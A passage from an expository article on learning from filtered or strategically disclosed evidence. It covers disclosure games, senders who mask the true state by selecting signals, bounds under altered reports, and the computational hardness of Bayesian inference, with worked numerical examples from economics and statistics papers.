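With the 80% test, for example, Bob's belief will be 0.86 after a pass and 0.27 after a fail. Anne puts the chance of a pass at 0.32, so she expects Bob's belief to average 0.32 × 0.86 + 0.68 × 0.27 = 0.46. The theorem is that when there are two possible states, each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior.

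In the proof, both people multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so Bob's odds stay at six times Anne's whatever the result. The curve of Bob's probability against Anne's bends downwards. A more informative test spreads Anne's possible beliefs more widely around 0.2, and a wider spread lowers the average height of such a curve.

A sender who stays silent, like Anne, knows something that the receiver does not. The effect of a second sender depends on what the first one pays for. Suppose the first sender wants the receiver to believe that the drug works, the receiver assigns that a probability of 0.5 after silence, and the second sender's report is as informative as an 80% test.

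- *Disclosure costs 0.1.* A sender whose evidence justifies a belief of 0.6 would gain 0.1 by disclosing it, just enough to cover the cost. With a second sender, the first expects the receiver's belief to rise to 0.536 even after silence. Disclosure now gains only 0.064, so the first sender stays silent.
- *Concealment costs 0.1.* A sender whose evidence justifies only 0.4 would gain 0.1 by hiding it, just enough to cover the penalty. With a second sender, the first expects the receiver's belief to fall to 0.464 after silence. Hiding the evidence now gains only 0.064, so the first sender discloses it.
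- *Neither costs anything.* A sender on the borderline has evidence that justifies exactly the belief that silence produces. There is no disagreement for the second sender to correct, so the first discloses the same evidence as before.

These calculations assume that the receiver's interpretation of silence stays fixed, but Kartik and colleagues show that the direction of the effect is the same when the receiver adjusts too. The direction is also the same whether the two senders have opposed or similar aims, provided that their evidence is independent given the truth and each sender's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the receiver's belief. If disclosure is costly, consulting a second sender, even an opponent of the first, may lead the first to withhold so much that the receiver ends up worse off.

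Penalties for concealment avoid this problem. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Where such penalties apply, each additional sender gives the receiver new information and makes the other senders disclose more. Better outside information has a similar effect when falsification is costly. A sender who expects that information to correct a false impression has less to gain from creating one, so the sender exaggerates less and the report reveals more.

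## Check whether the reports can reveal the truth at all

More reports from a single sender help only if the sender can't make them look the same in different states. To check this, the receiver works out how often each report would appear under every reporting strategy open to the sender in state A, then does the same for state B. If some strategy in A produces the same distribution of reports as some strategy in B, even infinitely many reports may not distinguish the two states. Statisticians then call the state *unidentified*.

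Cheap talk always fails this test, because the sender can send the same messages in every state. Even a sender who has to show genuine evidence can sometimes hide the state.

### One signal out of two

*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) studies a sender who reports every period, such as a company that wants to keep a good credit rating. The state is good or bad and never changes. Each period the sender sees two new signals and must show the receiver exactly one of them. In the symmetric version of the model, each signal independently matches the state with probability φ > 1/2.

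In the good state, both signals are good with probability φ², and the sender then has to show a good one. Both are bad with probability (1 − φ)², and the sender then has to show a bad one. In all other periods the sender has one of each and can choose. The long-run share of good signals shown can therefore be anything from φ² to 1 − (1 − φ)². In the bad state it can be anything from (1 − φ)² to 1 − φ². The two ranges overlap if the lowest share in the good state is no higher than the highest share in the bad state:

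φ² ≤ 1 − φ², so φ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71

| φ | Good signals shown in the good state | Good signals shown in the bad state | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% to 96% | 4% to 36% | none |
| 0.6 | 36% to 84% | 16% to 64% | 36% to 64% |

At φ = 0.8, the receiver eventually learns the state. But at φ = 0.6, a sender who knows the state can show a good signal half the time in both states. In the good state, both signals are good in 36% of periods and mixed in 48%, so the sender shows the good one in (0.50 − 0.36)/0.48 = 29% of the mixed periods. In the bad state, both signals are good in 16% of periods, so the sender shows the good one in (0.50 − 0.16)/0.48 = 71% of the mixed periods. Each report is then equally likely in both states, so the receiver's belief never changes.

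The sender can hide the state more easily with more signals to choose from. If the sender could pick one of N signals each period, it could hide the state whenever φ<sup>N</sup> ≤ 1/2, so four signals per period would be enough at φ = 0.8.

### How much the sender can slow learning

Even when the ranges do not overlap, the sender can delay the receiver. At φ = 0.8, the sender causes the longest delay by showing the misleading signal whenever there is one, so the receiver sees 64% good signals in the good state and 36% in the bad state. A good signal then multiplies the odds by only 0.64/0.36 = 1.8, compared with 4 if the sender picked a signal at random. The receiver needs about five times as many reports to become equally certain.

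Reacting to earlier reports does not help the sender in the long run. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) proves this for a fixed number of reports. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to receivers who stop once they are confident enough. In both cases, how close the sender can make the report distributions in the two states determines how fast the receiver learns.

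In the example, if the state is bad, the sender can never show a good signal with a probability above 0.36, regardless of past reports. Suppose the receiver starts at even odds, multiplies the odds in favour of the good state by 16/9 for each good signal and divides them by 16/9 for each bad one. If the state is bad, the probability that these odds ever reach 100 to 1 is at most 1 in 100, whatever the sender does.

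### Either guaranteed learning or almost free manipulation

Bird and Frug prove a result for any finite number of states, samples and reports, and any rule about which reports the sender may issue after each sample. If no two states have a report distribution in common, the receiver's belief converges to the truth whatever the sender does, which they call a manipulation-proof law of large numbers. If all the states share more than one report distribution, a sender who knows the state can produce any pattern of long-run beliefs with finitely many possible beliefs that average to the prior.

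The sender does this by using the frequency of good signals as a code. Let φ = 0.6 and let the good state have a prior probability of 0.3. In either state, the sender can show good signals 40% or 60% of the time. In the good state, the sender always chooses 60%. In the bad state, the sender chooses 60% with probability 3/7 and 40% otherwise, then sticks to that choice. The receiver eventually learns which frequency the sender is using. A frequency of 40% proves that the state is bad, while 60% leaves a belief of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5 that it is good. The sender therefore produces a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a belief of 0 with probability 0.4, which average to the prior of 0.3.

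This shows what the sender *could* do, but a sender who can't commit to a strategy also needs a reason to follow it. Suppose a rating agency accepts the company in every period when it believes the good state has a probability of at least 1/2. In one equilibrium, the company shows a good signal whenever it has one until the agency accepts it, then switches to the 29% and 71% rates, which freeze the agency's belief. Four good signals in a row would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.56, where it would stay. A company in the good state then has no reason to deviate, because its signals no longer change the agency's belief.

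The agency then eventually accepts the company permanently with a probability between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.30 if it learned the truth. No strategy can achieve more than 0.60, and Bird and Frug construct equilibria that come arbitrarily close to it. In this example, these equilibria require an initial belief of at most 0.43. If the initial belief is between 0.43 and 0.50, every equilibrium falls short of the maximum by some fixed amount.

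### What overlap leaves open

When the ranges overlap, the sender can hide the state but may not do so. A receiver who knows more about senders' behaviour can narrow the ranges before applying the test. If senders in the good state always show a good signal when they have one, good signals appear 84% of the time at φ = 0.6. Senders in the bad state can show them at most 64% of the time, so the receiver learns the truth. If senders in the good state instead pick a signal at random, good signals appear 60% of the time, and senders in the bad state can match that rate. They can do so whenever 1 − φ² is at least φ, which holds for φ up to about 0.62.

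The test also has to compare whole distributions, because averages can match when distributions do not. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, an analyst draws three numbers, removes one as unrepresentative and reports the average of the other two. In the positive state, each number is 2 with probability 47%, 0 with probability 33% and −2 with probability 19%. In the negative state, the probabilities of 2 and −2 are reversed. The analyst can make the reports average zero in both states by always removing the highest number in the positive state and the lowest in the negative one. But a report of −1 appears 24.7% of the time in the positive state and 22.5% of the time in the negative one, so a receiver who sees enough reports can tell the states apart. If the probabilities are closer, at 44%, 33% and 22%, the analyst can make the entire distribution of reports the same in both states by removing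 different numbers at carefully chosen rates.

With more than two states, reports may distinguish some states but not others. Suppose signals are good 20%, 50% or 80% of the time in a low, medium or high state. A sender who must show one of two signals can make the share of good reports anywhere from 4% to 36% in the low state, 25% to 75% in the medium state, and 64% to 96% in the high state. The receiver can always tell low from high, but the sender can make the medium state look like either. If the medium state has a high enough prior probability, this can prevent the receiver from ever becoming confident that the state is low or high. For example, if the prior probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a sender in the medium state can imitate the low state half the time and the high state the other half. The receiver then assigns the medium state a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, whichever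 state is true.

### A sender who starts out knowing nothing

A sender needs private information to hide the state, but can collect it over time. Bird and Frug consider a bureaucrat who wants to prevent reform and a politician who will enact one of two opposite reforms once she is sure enough which is right. The two states are equally likely, and at first neither person knows more than the other. The bureaucrat again sees two signals each period and must show one.

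With φ = 0.6, the first report is always informative. When the bureaucrat has one signal of each kind, he doesn't know which state he is in, so he must show the good one at the same rate α in both states. A good signal then appears with probability 0.36 + 0.48α in the good state and 0.16 + 0.48α in the bad state, a difference of 0.20 for any α.

However, each period also leaves him with a signal that the politician has not seen. Suppose he shows one of his two signals at random in each of the first seven periods. In the eighth, if he has one signal of each kind, he shows the one that contradicts the majority of his seven hidden signals. That majority is right 71.0% of the time, so he shows the good signal in 29.0% of mixed cases in the good state and 71.0% in the bad state. This is slightly more than he needs to cancel the difference, and he can correct it by occasionally showing the signal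 that agrees with the majority. Five or six hidden signals would not be enough, because their majority is right only 68.3% of the time (counting ties as half right). At φ = 0.65 he would need eleven.

In Bird and Frug's proof, the bureaucrat repeats a rule like this forever, ignoring later signals if necessary. That step fails if he keeps using the same seven signals. The share of good signals would settle at 36% or 84% in the good state and at 16% or 64% in the bad one, so the politician could tell the states apart. The bureaucrat has to add new signals to his count and adjust the rule. Working through the ninth and tenth periods shows that he then has more private information than he needs, whatever he has shown since the seventh.

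The politician learns only from the first seven reports. Even if all seven agree, the odds are 1.5<sup>7</sup>, or 17 to 1, a probability of 0.945. If she requires 95% certainty, she never enacts either reform.

### Bounds when the receiver knows only how much is altered

A receiver who does not know how a sender alters reports may still know roughly how many are altered. Suppose honest senders would publish a certain report with probability 0.45 in state A and 0.10 in state B, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Someone then replaces at most a share ε of all reports, chosen without regard to their content. The mixture formula applies again, with an honest share of at least 1 − ε, but the receiver does not know the probability that a replacement is this particular report. It could be anything from 0 to 1 and could differ between states. With ε = 0.1, the report's probability is between 0.9 × 0.45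 = 0.405 and 0.405 + 0.1 = 0.505 in state A, and between 0.09 and 0.19 in state B. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 0.405/0.19 = 2.1 and 0.505/0.09 = 5.6. From even prior odds, the probability of A is between 0.68 and 0.85, instead of 0.82.

The lower bound falls to 1 when ε reaches 0.26. If the receiver records only whether this report appears, the two ranges of probabilities also meet at this value of ε, and the sender can hide the state completely.

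The same rate of alteration matters much more for rare reports. If the honest probabilities were 0.0045 and 0.0010, their ratio would still be 4.5, but with 10% of reports altered, the actual ratio could be anywhere from 25 to 1 against A to 116 to 1 in favour.

The bounds also widen if the person altering reports can choose which ones to replace. That person could remove every instance of this report in state B, which would make it conclusive evidence for A, so the ratio has no upper limit. They could also lower the report's probability to 0.35 in state A and raise it to 0.20 in state B, so the ratio could be as low as 1.75.

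Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, make the same distinction for a receiver who has many reports and wants to know the distribution of the evidence behind them. Suppose 30% of households in a large survey report an income below some level, and at most 10% of the answers are wrong. If errors are unrelated to income, the true share is between 22% and 33%. If errors may be related to income, the range is 20% to 40%. Surveying more households makes the 30% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow these bounds. Horowitz and Manski argue that it is more natural to estimate the bounds than to pick a single figure the data cannot identify.

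### Combining many reports

When a receiver combines many reports, a few altered ones can outweigh the rest if the receiver takes every report at face value. Peter Huber showed in 1965 that the best test against such alterations puts upper and lower limits on how much any single report can count. These limits depend on ε, the fraction of reports assumed to be altered. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog show in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) that even slightly underestimating ε can make the test fail completely.

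Their example has three possible reports. With ε-values chosen for illustration, suppose the honest probabilities are as follows:

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 49% | 50.8% | 0.2% |
| State B | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Report 3 would prove A if every report were honest. A receiver who allows for 0.1% of reports being altered multiplies the odds in favour of A by at most 2.0 for each report 3. But if 0.2% are altered, and someone changes all of them to report 3, then report 3 appears as often in state B as it would in state A with honest reporting. When B is true, the receiver's odds then move towards A on average, and with enough reports the receiver becomes certain of A. Allowing for the full 0.2% would reduce the factor for report 3 to about 1.016.

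Overestimating ε is safer, but it can greatly increase the number of reports the receiver needs.

### Acting on the worst case

Some receivers have no prior to combine with the bounds and choose the action with the best worst case instead. Rosenthal (2025), in *Identification Design*, shows how a researcher can exploit this rule by deciding which true data to disclose. His example has a hidden patient characteristic, which could be severity, and these results for 1,000 patients:

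| | Recovered without treatment | Recovered with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0 of 400 | 0 of 100 |
| Mild cases | 50 of 100 | 100 of 400 |
| All cases | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

Half of the patients are mild cases, so with the full data the policymaker can work out that 25% would recover if nobody were treated and 12.5% if everyone were, which makes not treating the right choice. If the researcher discloses only the last row, the policymaker has to consider that patients may have received whichever option suited them. The policymaker then chooses treatment, because in the worst case nobody would have recovered under the option they didn't receive, and treating everyone would lead to 100 recoveries while treating nobody would lead to 50.

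Rosenthal proves that in treatment studies of this kind, a researcher can make any treatment the policymaker's best worst-case choice by withholding a single dimension of the data. Knowing the researcher's aim may not help, because the researcher can choose a disclosure that would have served that aim equally well in every state consistent with the disclosure, so the policymaker can't rule out any of those states. Requiring researchers to register their analysis in advance helps because it limits what they can choose to disclose.

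### Falling back on the prior

A receiver who knows that someone may be tampering can always ignore the report and keep the prior, which guarantees a certain average accuracy whatever the sender does. In any equilibrium, the receiver must therefore do at least this well on average. If the sender can write anything and wants the receiver to be as wrong as possible, the receiver learns nothing but does no worse than with the prior alone. If the sender can tamper only some of the time, the report may improve the receiver's accuracy.

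The earlier company has a 0.3 chance of good prospects. We can measure the receiver's error as the squared difference between their belief and the truth (1 for good, 0 for bad). A receiver who keeps the prior has an average error of 0.21. If half of senders are honest and the other half always say "good", updating correctly reduces the average error to 0.16.

The guarantee depends on the receiver having the right idea of how often senders tamper. Suppose every sender says "good" regardless of the truth:

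| What the receiver assumes | Belief after "good" | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is honest | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Half of senders are honest | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Everybody is honest | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The guarantee is also an average calculated from the receiver's own prior, so it offers little protection if that prior is badly wrong. A receiver who goes back to the prior at any sign of tampering wastes evidence. In the example with ε = 0.1, the report still favoured A by at least 2.1 to 1.

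More reports can make the error worse when nobody suspects tampering. In the earlier example, the sender must show one of two signals at φ = 0.6, and the receiver may believe that the sender picks at random. In the bad state, the sender can make 60% of all reports good by showing the good signal in 92% of mixed periods. The reports then look exactly like an honest sender's reports in the good state. After 100 reports, the receiver will typically put the odds of the good state at about 3,300 to 1, and nothing in the reports will ever reveal the mistake.

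Now suppose the receiver thinks one sender in a hundred would do this. If 60% of the reports are good, they will eventually rule out an honest sender in the bad state but not a dishonest one, so they can never favour the good state by more than about 100 to 1. If the good state had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its probability would never rise above about 9%.

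## Check whether the inference can be computed

Reports can distinguish the states in principle and still be useless to a receiver who cannot do the calculation. The receiver has to infer the state from the report and the sender's reporting strategy. If the receiver doesn't know that strategy, they first have to work it out from what the sender wants. Either calculation can be quick or too slow to be practical.

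### Working backwards from a report

Suppose the sender observes a whole number x from 0 to 32, and the receiver wants to know whether x is odd. The sender publishes the remainder when x³ is divided by 33. If x is 5, then x³ is 125 and the report is 26. No other x gives 26, so the report determines whether x is odd, and the receiver can find x by trying all 33 possibilities.

The encryption method RSA uses rules of this kind with divisors of more than 600 digits. A computer still needs only a fraction of a second to produce the report, but it cannot try every x, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work backwards. Cryptographers have proved that any method for guessing whether x is odd noticeably better than chance could be used to recover the whole of x. The correct posterior is therefore exactly 0 or 1, yet the receiver is stuck at 1/2. In the unidentified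 cases, by contrast, even unlimited computing power would not have helped. (The receiver here would succeed at once if someone revealed the divisor's prime factors. For 33, these are 3 and 11, and they lead to a shortcut: raise 26 to the seventh power, divide by 33, and the remainder is 5.)

Few senders encrypt their reports, but ordinary rules can be just as hard to reverse. Suppose a company's accounts involve 200 facts, each equally likely to be true or false. An auditor signs the accounts if they pass 800 checks, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "the customer paid, returned the goods, or appears in the list of debts". The auditor can run these checks quickly. But a reader who sees the signature can't work out the probability that a particular customer paid without finding what share of the passing combinations include that payment, and there are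 2<sup>200</sup> combinations to consider.

Even deciding whether *any* combination passes is a standard NP-hard problem. This means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The auditor example is a small *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each depends directly on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them to within a fixed error is also NP-hard. These results concern the worst cases. For example, exact calculation is fast in a network without loops.

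### What makes a case easy

The inference can be too hard to compute even when there are only two states, as in the encryption example, where x was either odd or even. The number of possible bodies of evidence matters more, because the receiver has to sum over all those the sender might have had. Ten coin flips allow only 1,024 sequences, which a computer can list immediately.

Even with many possible worlds, the inference is easy to compute if the report depends on only one number. A population of 100 people, each sick or healthy, allows 2<sup>100</sup> possible worlds. Suppose each person is sick with probability 0.1 in a mild outbreak and 0.2 in a severe one, independently of the others, and a health office issues a warning if at least 15 are sick. The receiver needs to consider only the 101 possible totals. A warning has probability 0.07 in a mild outbreak and 0.92 in a severe one, so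 it favours a severe outbreak by about 13 to 1. If people infect each other through a network of contacts, however, the total leaves out relevant information, and this shortcut may fail.

A strategy is also easy to reverse if a higher truth always produces a higher report. The receiver can guess a true value, calculate the report it would have produced, and raise or lower the guess to match the actual report. On a scale from 0 to 100, halving the remaining range 20 times locates the truth to within 0.0001. With normal distributions and linear strategies, the receiver can skip the search and calculate the answer with one weight and one subtraction.

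### Finding the strategy by removing one group at a time

Working out what a sender would do is harder, because the best report depends on how receivers will read it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives a step-by-step solution for evidence that senders can withhold but not forge. It finds the equilibrium in which senders disclose everything if doing so doesn't hurt them, and receivers take any unexpected report at face value.

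In one of Jiang's examples, a sender has some number of documents and can show any number of them. Good and bad states are equally likely. In either state, half of senders have no documents. The chance of having exactly n documents, for n of 1 or more, is 1/2<sup>n+1</sup> in the good state and 1/3<sup>n</sup> in the bad one. Having exactly one document is therefore slightly bad news, with a 0.43 probability of a good state, while having two or more is good news.

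The receiver starts with groups of senders who could pass only for each other. Here these are the senders with no documents, those with at most one, those with at most two, and so on:

| Senders in the group | Probability of a good state |
|---|---|
| No documents | 0.500 |
| At most one | 0.474 |
| At most two | 0.481 |
| At most three | 0.489 |

Senders with at most one document form the group with the lowest probability of a good state, 0.474. They all show nothing, so the receiver should assign that probability after silence. The receiver then removes this group and repeats the comparison for the rest. Senders with exactly two documents have a probability of 0.529, lower than that of any larger group that includes them, so they form the next group and disclose both. Senders with more documents also disclose them all.

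Rappoport works in the opposite direction and starts with the group that has the highest probability. The two methods agree when the number of possible bodies of evidence is finite. In Jiang's example the number is infinite, and Rappoport's method cannot start because no group has the highest probability. Senders with at least ten documents have a higher probability than those with at least nine, those with at least eleven have a higher one still, and so on.

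A receiver who guesses the sender's strategy instead of calculating it may guess wrong. Jiang considers a hedge fund manager who can choose the starting date of a published trading record. In equilibrium, some managers include early losses that they could have left out. The more obvious strategy is to pick the date that gives the largest surplus of good weeks over bad ones, and to publish nothing if every possible record has more bad weeks than good. But if all managers with such poor records published nothing, receivers would judge silence so harshly that those with only slightly poor records would do better to publish.

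Computing the inference also requires choosing the right equilibrium when there are several. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) studies senders whose preferences do not depend on their evidence. It shows that every equilibrium divides senders into groups ranked by payoff, and that removing one group at a time can produce any equilibrium in no more steps than there are sender types. In one example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country, and can reveal this or stay silent. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. A voter gains 1 from choosing the right challenger, 0 from choosing the wrong one, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent.

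If the incumbent is always silent, the voter stays at even odds and re-elects him. In other equilibria, silence makes the voter at least 90% sure that one particular challenger is right, and the incumbent always loses. Gieczewski and Titova reject these because the incumbent could announce that he would stay silent in either case, and the voter would have no reason to doubt him. Their test amounts to removing the group with the highest available payoff at each step. With three or more types of sender, this procedure sometimes stops without a solution because no equilibrium passes the test.

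### When there are too many possible datasets

Jiang's procedure takes few steps when all senders can be put in a single ranking from least to most evidence. With 1,000 levels of evidence, the receiver compares at most about 500,000 groups. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) also gives an algorithm for constructing an equilibrium when senders can be ranked this way.

Without a single ranking, the number of groups can grow exponentially, but the receiver doesn't have to list them. When there are two states, finding the group with the lowest probability is the same kind of problem as planning an open-pit mine, where miners must remove the blocks above a block before they can dig it out. Standard network methods solve such problems in time that grows moderately with the number of blocks, which here correspond to possible bodies of evidence.

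The number of possible datasets is the main obstacle. If the owner of a prediction algorithm has up to 3,000 test records, each with one of four outcomes, there are 3.4 trillion possible combinations of counts. With 20 outcomes, even a limit of 100 records allows about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Gao notes that the iterative method is too demanding for datasets of this kind, and replaces the datasets with a continuous approximation. The approximation ignores random variation in the proportions, so the owner's evidence depends only on the state (whether the algorithm is good or bad) and the amount of data. The possible datasets then form two lines, one for each state.

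The earlier calculation assumed that owners show as many good-looking records as they can. This assumption holds only if larger reports are always at least as convincing. Suppose instead that half of owners have datasets with sizes centred on 750 records, and the other half have datasets with sizes centred on 2,250. Both distributions fall off evenly to zero at 1,500, so nobody has exactly that many records.

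If all owners showed as many records as they could, a report of 1,000 would prove that the algorithm was good, because faking it would take 1.5 times as many records, and an owner with 1,500 would show them all. A report of 1,500 would prove that the algorithm was bad, because no honest owner has that many. Owners who could show 1,500 would therefore show 1,000 instead.

Gao averages over the range where this happens, a step called ironing. In this example, every report of about 580 to 1,790 records gives a probability of 0.38 that the algorithm is good. Some owners in this range show fewer records than they could, in proportions that make all these reports equally convincing. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, and extra outcome categories would not slow it down unless they changed the factor of 1.5. With three or more states, Gao works downwards from the most favourable belief,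 finding at each level how much data a sender needs and which state is easiest to imitate.

### What is hard about cheap talk and persuasion

A cheap-talk game always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so finding an equilibrium is easy, but finding a good one can be hard. Yakov Babichenko and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best equilibrium for the sender is NP-hard, even approximately. The problem can be solved efficiently if the number of states is fixed, if the receiver has only two actions, or if the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action.

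Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu studied senders who commit to a strategy in advance and a receiver who chooses among many actions with independent, uncertain payoffs. They proved in 2016 that if the payoffs follow different distributions, computing the sender's highest possible average payoff is at least as hard as counting the combinations that would satisfy the auditor. If all the payoffs follow the same distribution, the calculation is fast.

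Both results concern the search for the best strategy. A sender who cannot find it will use another, and the receiver needs to know which one the sender uses. In the experiment with coloured urns, most senders departed from the theory at least sometimes, even though the best strategy was simple. So a rough description of how senders behave may be more useful to a receiver than an exact equilibrium.

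### Believing an honest speaker can be impossible to compute

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues that filtered evidence can cause problems even if the speaker never lies and follows a rule simple enough for the listener to predict the next statement. He calls the result a theorem or conjecture and sketches a proof.

The argument uses *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. A program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic by checking every possible proof in turn. But no program can correctly sort all the sentences the axioms prove from all those they disprove. Something is *computable* if a program can work it out to any desired precision in finite time.

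Demski shows that a Bayesian listener cannot have all four of these properties:

- The listener gives some probability to every program that the speaker might be using to produce statements.
- The listener believes that whatever the speaker asserts is true.
- The listener avoids plain contradictions, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- The listener's beliefs are computable.

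Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another.

1. The listener gave some probability to this from the start. As the recital continues, rival explanations fail, and the probability that the speaker is listing all the theorems rises above one half, say to 0.6.
2. The listener must now give every theorem at least a 0.6 chance of turning up eventually, including theorems the speaker has not yet reached.
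3. Because the listener trusts the speaker, every theorem must have a probability of at least 0.6 of being true.
4. Every sentence that the axioms disprove is the negation of a theorem, so it can have a probability of at most 0.4.
5. A program that computed the listener's beliefs could therefore sort the provable sentences from the disprovable ones by checking which side of one half they fall on. No program can do this, so the beliefs are not computable.

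Demski argues that Bayesian probability requires the listener to have already worked out every consequence of a hypothesis. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will assert a sentence, the listener must treat that assertion as at least as probable as the hypothesis. Demski was responding to critics who asked why the listener could not be wrong about which sentences are theorems, and expect the speaker to deny a theorem that comes later in the list.

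A listener can't realistically expect perfect honesty, but a little doubt doesn't solve the problem. If the listener is 90% sure that the speaker is listing all the theorems, and thinks each assertion has at least a 99% chance of being true, they must still give every theorem a probability of at least 89%. The listener would have to doubt some of the speaker's future assertions much more, for example by trusting only those short enough to check.

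The example is also purely logical, and Demski acknowledged that he had no practical one. An ordinary receiver hears a limited number of claims about a limited set of facts, and a computer could always work out the posterior with enough time, so the argument matters more as a warning about ideal reasoning. In the later discussion, Demski accepted that the result would be better presented as a limit on how richly an agent can learn about logic. He had framed it in terms of filtered evidence because that problem led him to it.

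One solution is to stop requiring beliefs to be fully consistent at every moment. *Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs place bets. It adjusts the prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A listener who used it could be confident that the speaker was listing all the theorems and still doubt a particular theorem for a while. The beliefs are computable and become consistent in the long run, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

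### Is partisan news too hard to analyse?

A response to Demski offered partisan news as the missing practical example. Two camps of news sources each want to win the receiver over. Each camp contains some accurate reporters, but the receiver doesn't know how many. A receiver who comes to accept one camp's view will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. According to the response, maintaining rational opinions is then numerically intractable, and sometimes impossible to compute. The response contains no mathematical definition of the network and no proof, and a commenter asked for both.

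The features it describes do not by themselves make the calculation hard. Suppose each camp has 20 sources commenting on one yes-or-no question. Loyal sources always repeat their camp's line, "yes" for camp A and "no" for camp B. Independent sources are right 80% of the time. The share of independent sources in each camp is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. In camp A, 14 sources say "yes" and 6 say "no", and in camp B, 18 say "no" and 2 say "yes".

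There are two possible answers and two possible shares for each camp, so the receiver has to consider only eight combinations, which include both rival views of the world. Camp A's reports favour "no" by 14 to 1, because six dissenters would be very unlikely if the camp's line were true. Camp B's reports favour "no" by only 1.2 to 1. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "no" now has a probability of 0.95.

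The inference can become hard to compute if sources copy each other in unknown ways, or if hundreds of questions are linked so that the answer to each affects the credibility of the others. The receiver then has to work with a large Bayesian network with many loops. Approximation is fast for a fixed number of observations if no probability in the network is too close to 0 or 1, but the time that simple sampling methods need can multiply with each additional report.

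The response also points out that it is hard to know when to switch from one world view to the other. A program that searches by revising one belief at a time may never switch if every mixture of the two views is very improbable. Running separate searches from each camp's view and comparing the results reduces this risk.

Receivers can often avoid the calculation by checking the facts directly. Someone who reads the text of a new law or a court's judgment doesn't have to work out how forty sources might have distorted it.

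### Approximating the answer

When the receiver can describe the sender's strategy but can't work backward from the report, simulation is often the simplest approach. A program draws a state from the prior, draws evidence given that state, and applies the strategy to produce a report. It repeats this many times and keeps the runs whose report matches the real one. The fraction of kept runs with a good state is an estimate of the posterior probability that the state is good. About 600 matching runs are enough to estimate a probability near one half to within about 4 percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

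Simulated reports will rarely match the real one exactly. Even an honest owner of a good algorithm with exactly 1,000 test records would produce the counts 600, 200, 100 and 100 only about once in 17,000 runs. The receiver can accept approximate matches, or compare only the features that matter, such as the size of the report and the share of each outcome. Either choice changes the question slightly, so the receiver should check that the estimate stays about the same as the match gets closer. Simulation is hopeless in the auditor example because, if the checks are chosen at random, fewer than one run in 10<sup>46</sup> would pass them all.

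If the receiver doesn't know the sender's strategy, they can consider a few plausible candidates instead of the full range, like the pools of one and ten balls in the urn example. At least one should allow for serious dishonesty, because a strategy left off the list can never gain probability, however well it fits the reports.

A receiver who can't assign probabilities to the candidates can still calculate the posterior for each and report the range. If a sender shows an A and might have drawn one, ten or fifty balls, the probability of a red urn ranges from 0.50 to 0.82. Any weighting of the three candidates gives a probability within this range. A receiver who would act only if the probability were above 0.9 can therefore decide not to act without knowing how many balls the sender drew.
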